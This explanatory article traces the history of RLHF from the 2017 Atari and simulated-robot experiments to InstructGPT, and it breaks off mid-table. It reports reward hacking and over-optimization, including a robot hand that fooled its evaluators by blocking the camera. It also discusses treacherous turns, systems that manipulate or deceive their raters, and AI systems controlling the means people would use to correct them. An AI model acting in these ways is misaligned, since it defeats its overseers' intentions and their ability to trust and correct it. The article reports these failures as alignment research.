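# From deep RL from human preferences to InstructGPT: how OpenAI developed RLHF, 2017–2022

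## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and pick the best one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns, by trial and error, to produce outputs that the second program scores highly. The method is best known from ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Its modern form dates from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used it on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019 and used it in 2022 to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

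*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) uses the term RLHF for methods that combine feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimization. The terms "reward" and "policy" come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning much older than RLHF.

### Learning a game by trial and error

In reinforcement learning a program, usually called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Nobody shows it the right moves. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses Montezuma's Revenge as a running example. In this old Atari game, the player steers an explorer through a maze of underground rooms. The agent's input is the current screen image, or the last few images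 so that movement is visible. Several times a second it chooses one action from a fixed set, such as "left" or "jump". The reward is whatever the game adds to the score.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In each situation, the policy assigns a probability to every available action, and in modern systems a neural network computes those probabilities. At first the agent acts almost at random. It plays, the training algorithm makes the actions that led to points a little more likely, and the agent plays again with the changed policy. The goal is a policy that collects the most total reward, averaged over many games. During training, the agent has to keep trying actions that do not currently look best, because otherwise it might never find out that one of them is better. One simple method is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time.

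The agent learns only from the reward. Montezuma's Revenge is one of the hardest Atari games for reinforcement learning agents because points are rare. An agent that moves at random hardly ever scores, so the algorithm has almost nothing to reinforce. But the game does have a score, which its programmers defined decades ago, and researchers can use it as the reward function.

### Why nobody can write the reward for a good summary

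Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) write in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that a computer can calculate the training signal for a video game, but that for many other tasks an accurate signal has to come from a person.

Researchers have long scored news summaries with automatic measures such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. If the reference is "The court upheld the ban on Tuesday", then "The court lifted the ban on Tuesday" shares six of its seven words but reports the opposite, while "Judges left the prohibition in place" is correct but shares only one. A system trained on this count would learn to prefer the wrong sentence. The example is exaggerated, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) cites several earlier studies in which ROUGE tracked human judgement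 poorly. The paper's own standard was how faithfully a summary conveys the original to someone who can read only the summary. A person can apply that standard in a minute or so, but nobody knows how to turn it into a formula.

Physical tasks pose the same difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot meant to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but is not what people wanted.

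One way around the problem is to have people demonstrate the task and train the system to copy them. This works only where someone can do the task, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a system that only imitates cannot do much better than the people it imitates. Another way is to have a person score every attempt, but this is impractical because a reinforcement learning agent may need thousands of hours of experience. RLHF also relies on human judgements but needs far fewer of them, because a network learns from a modest number and then does the rest of the scoring.

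### Base models and supervised fine-tuning

The language-model work from 2019 onwards started from a system that could already write, unlike the game-playing agents of 2017, which learned from scratch. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. To produce text, it picks a token according to its predictions, adds it to the end, and repeats. A model that has only been trained to make these predictions, on a huge quantity of text mostly from the web, is called a base model.

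Base models contain a lot of knowledge but are awkward to use. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong base model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an amendment on plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Tülu 3's extra training included several methods besides RLHF, so RLHF alone cannot explain the difference, but the example does show how far a base model is from an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that predicting the next token on a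 web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Paid labelers write examples of good outputs, and the model continues its next-token training on those examples instead of raw web text. It learns to answer questions in the form of the examples. But it is still learning to imitate text token by token, and Stiennon and colleagues identify two problems with this. The training objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate all the examples, including the poor ones. RLHF instead evaluates each response as a whole and gives the model evidence about bad responses as well as good ones.

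### The loop in three steps

In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs. In 2017 they compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent's behaviour, and could choose one, call them equal, or say they were impossible to compare. With language models, labelers compare texts written in response to the same prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or an article to summarize. Researchers ask for comparisons because people struggle to give consistent numerical scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported this problem with fine-grained scores in early experiments, and found that comparisons were almost as useful in artificial tests. However, each comparison provides little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that one person provides a few hundred bits per hour.

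**A reward model learns to predict the comparisons.** The reward model (the 2017 paper calls it a reward predictor) is a neural network that takes in an output and returns a single number. For text, researchers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, the one that predicts tokens, with a layer that produces one score. No labeler ever supplied such a score, so something has to link scores to choices. The link is a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives output A the score r_A and output B the score r_B, then

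P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. It rises to about 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and researchers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

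Reward model scores use the same arithmetic as chess Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe the output of their reward model as an Elo score. A reward lead of 1 equals about 174 points on the usual chess scale.

Fitting the reward model means inferring scores from the labelers' choices. Training starts with arbitrary scores, calculates the probability that the rule assigns to each choice the labelers made, and adjusts the network to raise those probabilities. It does this by minimizing a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, summed over all comparisons. If the labeler chose A and the model scored A 1 point above B, the loss on that comparison is 0.31. If the model scored A 1 point below B, the loss is 1.31, and if it scored A 2 points below, the loss is 2.13.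 Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, so they change the scores the most. Because the network scores the content of an output, it can also score outputs that no labeler has seen, and the rest of the method depends on this.

The rule assumes that people's preferences fit on a single scale. If half the labelers like short answers and half like long ones, the best the model can do is score the two alike, which describes neither group. Casper and colleagues set out the usual formalism, in which a person's wishes match some reward function, and note that it departs from reality in several ways. On its own, the rule also treats a labeler as practically infallible when the gap in scores is large enough. Christiano and colleagues corrected for that by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

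**The policy trains against the reward model.** This step is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model replacing a game's score. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, since it already assigns a probability to every possible next token. It receives a prompt and writes a response, and the reward model returns one number for the whole text. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's language-model papers used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. No person has to judge these attempts. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

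The reward model only estimates what people want, and it is least reliable on outputs unlike those that people compared. Under hard training, a policy will learn to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Its scores keep rising while people like its outputs less, a failure known as over-optimization. The language-model papers limit this with a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started from. Another defence is to have people compare outputs of the improved policy, retrain the reward model with the new comparisons included, and then train the policy again. The 2017 system ran all three processes at the same time, while Stiennon and colleagues collected their comparisons in large batches.

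### The papers, 2017–2022

Learning from human ratings predates 2017. Lambert names TAMER as one of the first approaches close to modern RLHF. In TAMER, people scored an agent's actions and a reward model was trained on the scores. Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier papers on learning from ratings or rankings, and describe their own "key contribution" as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and much more complex behaviour.

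The main papers in the line from that work to InstructGPT are these.

| Date | Paper | System | Task | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Agents trained from scratch | Atari games and simulated robot movement | OpenAI, DeepMind |
| November 2018 | Ibarz and colleagues | Agents that first imitate human play | Nine Atari games | DeepMind, OpenAI |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Continuing text in a given style; summarizing news articles and Reddit posts | OpenAI |
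| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | GPT-3-style models, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters | Summarizing Reddit posts | OpenAI |
| September 2021 | Wu and colleagues | GPT-3 | Summarizing whole books | OpenAI |
| December 2021 | Nakano and colleagues | WebGPT, a GPT-3 model with a text-based web browser | Answering questions at paragraph length | OpenAI |
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT, made from GPT-3 | Following users' written instructions | OpenAI |

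## Why did safety researchers want to train AI on human judgements?

Many useful tasks lack a reward that anyone can write down, and that alone would have justified work on RLHF. Several of the people who developed it also had a longer-term reason. They expected AI systems to become much more capable and worried that very capable systems would pursue the wrong objectives. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the problem of making AI systems do what people want.

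Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on Atari games and simulated robots, began writing about human evaluation as a route to alignment in 2015, before he joined OpenAI. He wrote on his AI control blog with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he summarized the view he had held since 2015. He wrote that in the simplest plausible strategies for alignment, people evaluate a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Training then pushes the system towards actions that people rate highly.

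He contrasted this with attempts to formally describe everything people value, or to define mathematically what it means for a system to have a low impact on the world. His approach only requires people to recognize a good action when they see one, so nobody needs a theory of human values.

### How a system can exploit its reward

In *Scalable AI control*, an early post on Arbital, Christiano warned that developers might become better at building systems that pursue simple, measurable objectives than at building other kinds. If human values don't fit that form, the most capable systems will optimize rough substitutes for them. He added that this gap in ability did not seem to exist yet. In slides also titled *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) proposed that researchers aim to find an aligned version of whatever kind of AI turns out to work, and that this version be nearly as efficient.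 If it were much less efficient, developers would have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. RLHF suits this goal because a learned reward can replace a game score in almost any reinforcement learning algorithm.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) explained how simple objectives go wrong. Its six authors included Christiano and Dario Amodei, who was then at Google Brain and later became Christiano's manager at OpenAI. The paper's running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If designers notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using it, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. The paper used the term "reward hacking" for cases like these, where a system earns a high reward in a way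 that defeats the designer's purpose.

Safety researchers also cited a real case involving a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best-scoring ones. Its task was to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up the regular signal from a nearby computer, which satisfied the formal objective.

Amodei and colleagues argued that these different cases have common causes and can't all be put down to careless designers. A robot's sensors, for example, show it only part of the office, so a reward based on what it sees will always be incomplete. They expected the problem to grow as systems and their surroundings became more complex.

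"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also covers scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising a system when proper evaluation takes too much time or effort to do often. The ideal reward for a cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office, but nobody can do that for every training attempt. The paper suggests giving the agent the true reward only occasionally and having it learn to predict the reward the rest of the time, an idea taken largely from one of Christiano's blog essays. As a toy test, it proposes an agent that learns Atari games from a small number of reward signals. The 2017 experiments were close to this test, with human comparisons in place of the occasional scores.

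Over-optimization is the same problem with a learned reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) includes an example from Ibarz and colleagues, who trained a reward model on an Atari game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's real score in the game fell sharply. Leike and colleagues called this kind of failure "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach, but they also pointed to experiments in which people kept giving feedback during training and the problem did not develop.

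### Why Christiano built the simple version first

In 2023, Christiano gave a practical reason for having worked on basic RLHF, even though he never expected it to solve alignment. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked.

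The amount of human work required was a serious objection. In *Efficient feedback*, another early post on Arbital, Christiano compared the problem with image classification, where researchers can label a set of pictures once and train many models on it. Judgements of a system's own outputs are mostly useful only for that system, so each new system needs new judgements. Reinforcement learning adds to the work. A person who watched 1,000 hours of play at normal speed would need 125 eight-hour days. Christiano and colleagues concluded that they had to reduce the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude.

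Christiano also thought that a researcher's claim that RLHF would fail to fix some future problem would convince few people if nobody had built RLHF or seen the problem. Building it would let researchers study real failures. It would also provide a part that more ambitious methods needed, since they too involved learning from expensive feedback.

The choice of experiment fits this motive. When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered having a computer program supply the feedback. That would have been enough to show that a practical amount of feedback could train an agent, but Amodei convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

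The 2023 account partly defends RLHF against critics who thought it had sped up dangerous AI progress, so it needs checking against what Christiano and others wrote at the time. Those earlier writings support much of it. The 2017 paper's introduction cites concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", and the 2018 proposals explicitly build on learning from human judgements. But the account's claim about what most researchers believed before 2017 rests on Christiano's recollection of his conversations.

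### What he expected to go wrong

Christiano said basic RLHF could be unworkable because people may be unable to evaluate an action's consequences, or because a system may behave well until it is in a position to do harm.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, used user satisfaction to illustrate the difficulty of training a system on long-term consequences. Suppose developers want a system to benefit society in the long run. They cannot measure that directly, so they train it on how satisfied users say they are. Satisfaction may be a good guide at first, but a system that trains hard enough on the ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly. Developers could instead wait for the real consequences, as a government might judge an economic policy by several years of growth, but the system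 would get feedback far too slowly.

Alignment researchers call a sudden change from good to harmful behaviour a treacherous turn. They worry that a capable system might act well during training because it is supervised and cannot yet get away with anything else. Labelers would then see only good outputs, and the reward model would have nothing to penalize. Christiano pointed out that it is hard to estimate the chance of a treacherous turn during training, and that the harm might come too quickly for people to correct, even if they could recognize it.

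In a later interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, he described how correction could fail. If AI systems did most of the world's work and people then discovered that things were going badly, the systems might already control the means people would have used to hand the work to someone else.

He did not think either difficulty was certain to be fatal. In 2023 he wrote that it was unclear whether they would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society, including alignment research. He considered it an open empirical question whether deceptive systems would emerge despite simple countermeasures, and thought the existing arguments could not justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%. He also expected many of the solutions to keep the basic structure of learning from expensive evaluations.

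### Iterated amplification

Three proposals from 2018 try to help people evaluate work they could not judge alone. All of them could use RLHF as a component.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification, which builds up a system's abilities by having a person work with copies of it. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to the copies, and combines their answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly. At first the copies' answers are useless, so the person works alone and can answer only simple questions, which the system learns to answer. The person can then combine the copies' answers to simple questions to answer slightly harder ones, which the system learns to answer in turn. At each stage the person and the copies together should be a little more capable than a single copy, so the system always has something to learn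 from.

A person who is asked "what are the largest risks when implementing this design?" might be unable to keep a hundred-page design document in mind, but could ask about each component separately. Copies of the system would help split those questions further, until each one depended on a few facts that someone could check.

The paper's experiments tested the training process on five small computational tasks. In one, the system had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 64 times. The question is easy to split, because 64 shuffles are the same as 32 shuffles followed by another 32. The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved problems.

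But a hand-written program, rather than a person, split up the tasks. The authors acknowledged that the results did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. The experiments also used supervised learning. In many important applications, they suspected, developers would instead learn a reward function from the person and the assistants, then train the system to maximize it, which would be RLHF with assistants helping the human judge. Many of the proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) use the basic amplification framework, which shows how far the idea spread among alignment researchers.

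### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where a human judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every fact about Alaska and Bali, because each system has a reason to raise the objection that matters most. The method depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the researchers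 said would need testing in each setting.

They used the theory of computation to explain what debate could add. Suppose a quick and reliable program, H, replaces the judge. If one system proposes an answer x to a question q, H can confirm it when

∃x H(q, x)

which means that there is some x that H accepts. If an opponent may reply with an objection y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so there must be some x that H accepts whatever the objection. Each extra round of debate adds another step. Direct judging covers the class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Debates of sufficient length cover PSPACE, a class that is widely believed to be much larger and includes perfect play in board games with a limited number of turns. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and the authors presented it only as an analogy for debates in front of people.

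The debate experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels, and it identified 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were random. In the debates, one player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player beat all nine possible wrong answers for 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The honest player had an advantage in this game, but the judge was not a person, and the players found their moves by search, with full access to the judge.

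Irving and colleagues suggested using RLHF so that people would not have to judge every debate. A reward predictor trained on human verdicts, as in the 2017 paper, would judge most of them. They warned that people might believe whichever side confirms their existing opinions, and that training a very capable system to be convincing resembles training it to deceive. An opponent could expose an attempt to manipulate the judge, but that would not help in a treacherous turn, where the first successful attempt freed the system. Work on debate has continued, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) still uses human judgement to reward both systems.

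### Recursive reward modeling

Jan Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used the name reward modeling for essentially the same method as RLHF. He had also worked on the 2017 paper. The group proposed repeating the process, with agents from one round helping people give feedback in the next. The proposal relies on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.

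Suppose a user wants to train an agent to write a fantasy novel, but reading every draft would take far too long. The user can first train assistants, also by reward modeling, to summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. These tasks involve much less writing, and most educated people could do them. The user can then compare whole novels with the help of the assistants' reports, and use those comparisons to train the novel-writing agent. A more general agent might later help evaluate something even harder.

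Leike and colleagues described this as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation. They left open whether small errors by the assistants would grow from one round to the next. Gaps in the evaluation are also dangerous, because the novelist may change any aspect of the novel that no assistant checks in whatever way raises the score. They presented their proposal as a set of research questions and wrote that it "should not be understood as a plan" that would achieve alignment.

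All three proposals would eventually need systems that could work in ordinary language, but in 2018 such systems were still weak, so Irving and colleagues used images. Christiano had intended to finish a language-model version of RLHF in the first half of 2018 and to build a first amplification prototype around the end of that year. He later wrote that both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

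## What did the 2017 Atari and MuJoCo experiments show?

In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues reported that agents had learned simulated robot movements and several Atari games from half an hour to five hours of human judgement, without receiving the real score. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the project at OpenAI, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. Amodei had persuaded Christiano to use real people from the start, but the published experiments also included simulated feedback. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano called the project "surprisingly successful".

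### Hiding the score

The researchers used tasks that already had a reward function: eight robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and seven Atari games. They compared three ways of training an agent. The first used people's choices between clips of the agent's behavior. The second used the choices of a program, a "synthetic oracle", that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The third was ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. In the first two, the agent never received the true reward, but the researchers could use it to measure exactly how well the agent had done.

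The researchers removed hints about the task that an agent could pick up without receiving its reward. Atari games display the score on the screen, so the researchers covered it with a black area, along with the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. The robot simulations normally stop when the robot falls over, which would let the agent learn that falling is bad. The researchers let the simulation continue and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward, so the agent could learn about the penalty only through the labels.

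Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for the Atari games they first played for five minutes. Their instructions told them to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge each clip only by what they saw in it. In Pong, for example, knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle was good and letting it past the player's own paddle was bad. Comparisons took three to five seconds on average.

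Short clips also suited the robot tasks. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) that people find it hard to say whether a single action by a machine with many joints and a non-human body is good, but can more easily judge the result of a sequence of actions.

### How the algorithm worked

The three steps of RLHF ran at the same time. The agent trained on predicted reward while a person compared pairs of clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward predictor kept training on the new comparisons.

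The predictor gave a reward to every step of a clip, and the sum of those rewards was the clip's score:

R = r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … + r(oₖ, aₖ)

Here o is what the agent observed at a step, a is the action it took, and k is the number of steps in a clip, which was 25 for the Atari games. The Bradley–Terry rule then turned the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person would prefer one over the other. The person never said which of the 25 steps made a clip better, so the predictor had to infer this from what the preferred clips had in common. The agent could then learn from a reward at every step.

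Ibarz and colleagues write the correction for 10% random answers as 0.9P + 0.05, where P is the probability from the Bradley–Terry rule. The correction lowers a prediction of 73% to about 71%. It matters more when the predictor is confident and the labeler disagrees. If the predictor gives a clip a 99.9% chance and the labeler chooses the other one, the loss is 6.9 without the correction and about 3 with it, so a single mistaken answer has much less influence on the network.

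The researchers trained three predictor networks, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalized outputs. To decide which pairs of clips to show people, the system drew about ten times as many pairs as it needed, used each network to predict the person's choice, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If all three networks predicted that a person would prefer the left clip, the person's answer would probably provide little new information.

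The researchers trained the Atari policies with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which estimates how much reward to expect and reinforces actions that do better than that estimate. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. Both are policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly. They chose these methods because the reward predictor kept changing during training, and earlier work suggested that policy gradient methods could cope with a changing reward.

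The Atari runs began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained agent, and the rate of requests for comparisons then fell during training. The system needed a reasonable reward predictor from the start, but it also needed new labels later, when the agent reached situations that had not come up in early play.

### Results on robots and Atari games

With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, although training was less stable. At a few seconds per comparison, 700 labels take less than an hour. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where they did considerably better. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this guided the agent better than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

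Oddly, agents trained with 1,400 of the oracle's labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was "better shaped", meaning that it also rewarded the steps that usually led to success, which gave the agent feedback sooner. One of the paper's reviewers at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, found this unconvincing, because the oracle's choices contain less information than the reward that produced them. The conference version of the paper added two other possible causes: changes in the scale of the reward, and a bonus that kept the agent's actions varied.

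The Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human labels for each game, and the results varied a lot:

- On BeamRider and Pong, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with only 3,300 oracle labels.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, oracle labels eventually brought agents near that level, but more slowly. With human labels the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.
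- On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents improved substantially with oracle labels but never caught up.
- On Enduro, human labels beat ordinary reinforcement learning with the same type of algorithm. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns a reward for doing so. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which helped the agent learn.

On most of the Atari games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of oracle labels, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer oracle labels. Christiano and colleagues listed labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and uneven working hours as possible reasons. When contractors labelled in bursts, many of their labels covered a narrow stretch of the agent's training.

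*Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), was blunter about the failures. It described the Enduro result as superhuman but stated that the system "failed to work at all" on a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout.

Each curve for human feedback shows a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Results in deep reinforcement learning can differ a lot from one run to the next, so human feedback's better result on Ant could be partly luck. One of the researchers gave the feedback on two robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. A later reproduction, also titled *Learning from human preferences*, used simulated preferences to train an agent to play Pong and human preferences to train another to stay alongside other cars in Enduro. This suggests that the basic method works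 outside the original laboratories, but the reproduction did not test the comparisons between people and the oracle.

The claim that people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience is accurate. On Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a run. Leike, Martic and Legg put the figure at around 0.1%, as did Christiano and colleagues in the abstract for the conference proceedings.

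### Teaching a backflip

The researchers wanted the method to work on tasks that have no score, so they also used it to train three behaviours of that kind. In the best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. This took 900 comparisons, which one person made in less than an hour. The agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience during that time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

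OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. The function multiplied the speed of the robot's backward rotation by a sum of smaller terms for its height, the work of its joints and its backward movement. The person giving feedback did not need to think of any of these terms. The robot trained with this function did flip, but less elegantly than the one that had learned from comparisons.

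A second robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. With about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to drive alongside other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave the feedback themselves in all three cases and judged the results from videos, so these results have no scores to compare.

OpenAI also described a failure in a task where people gave all the feedback. A robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked to the people watching as if it were grasping. More labels of the same kind would not have helped, because people could not see what had really happened. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

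### Why the Pong agent kept rallying

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the algorithm one at a time to find out which ones mattered, using the oracle's labels. In one test, they collected all the labels at the start of training. On Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it could keep the ball going back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely.

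This happened because the agent's behaviour changed as it trained, so the early labels captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player seldom wins a point, so its clips probably taught the predictor much more about losing points than about winning them. Leike, Martic and Legg explained that once feedback stops, the predictor has to estimate the reward in situations that nobody has judged, and it can overestimate. The agent then learns to seek out those situations. In the Pong example, the agent treated an endless rally as better than winning or losing a point. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

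The other tests gave more mixed results. On some tasks, choosing the questions on which the predictors disagreed worked worse than choosing at random. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the reward varied widely, but neither was consistently better on Atari. On the robot tasks, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand any clip, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which people spent most of their time watching rather than working out what was going on.

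### What the feedback cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of Atari training on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25. They estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They argued that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since computing and labour now cost about the same. The estimate leaves out the cost of recruiting and training contractors, and it assumes 1,000 labels an hour. Ibarz and colleagues later assumed 750, which would raise the labour cost to about $48. Even so, these costs were low enough to rebut the objection that human feedback was far too expensive for training deep reinforcement learning agents, at least on Atari games.

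Christiano and colleagues presented the paper at NIPS in December 2017. The conference's reviewers had disagreed about how new it was. One considered the problem important and expected the paper to attract a lot of attention. Another called the method a trivial extension of earlier work, and a third found the contribution "rather incremental". The criticism was partly fair, because the paper presented its advance as one of scale. But the main doubt about learning from people had been whether it could scale, so demonstrating this mattered more than the algorithm's novelty suggests.

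OpenAI released RL-Teacher, an open-source package described in *Gathering human feedback*. It contains a reward predictor that works with any agent, an example agent, and a web page for comparing clips. Its algorithms included PPO, which OpenAI later used to train its language models.

Amodei told The Register that the results were so far limited to very simple environments (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017). He also suggested richer kinds of feedback, such as language or pointing to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour. These might let people communicate more in the same time than choosing "left" or "right".

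### Adding demonstrations

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tried another kind of richer feedback by having an expert game tester play the games first. The group was mostly from DeepMind, with Amodei and Geoffrey Irving from OpenAI. They wanted to fix a weakness in exploration. Early in training, an agent that learns only from comparisons behaves almost at random, so people see clips that are much alike, and their choices provide little information about how to play well.

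The agent first learned to imitate three to nine recorded games from the tester. People, or more often a synthetic oracle, then compared clips of its play, and it trained on the resulting reward model. In some runs the researchers also generated labels automatically by pairing the agent's early clips with clips of the tester's play and marking the tester's as better. They tested nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 comparisons per run. They also replaced the policy gradient algorithm with one based on deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward from each possible action. The method still worked, so it did not depend on one type of reinforcement learning, but the choice of algorithm greatly affected the scores. Without demonstrations, Enduro agents scored about 1,600 with the new algorithm and 0 with the old one, while BeamRider agents scored about 3,000 with the new algorithm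 and 10,000 with the old one.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They helped most on games that are hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents made no progress from comparisons alone.

This table gives average scores from Ibarz and colleagues. Both agents started from the tester's demonstrations. One then trained on the game's true reward, and the other on 6,800 oracle comparisons plus the free labels.

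| Game | Tester | Agent with true reward | Agent with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 5,170 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 310 | 85 |
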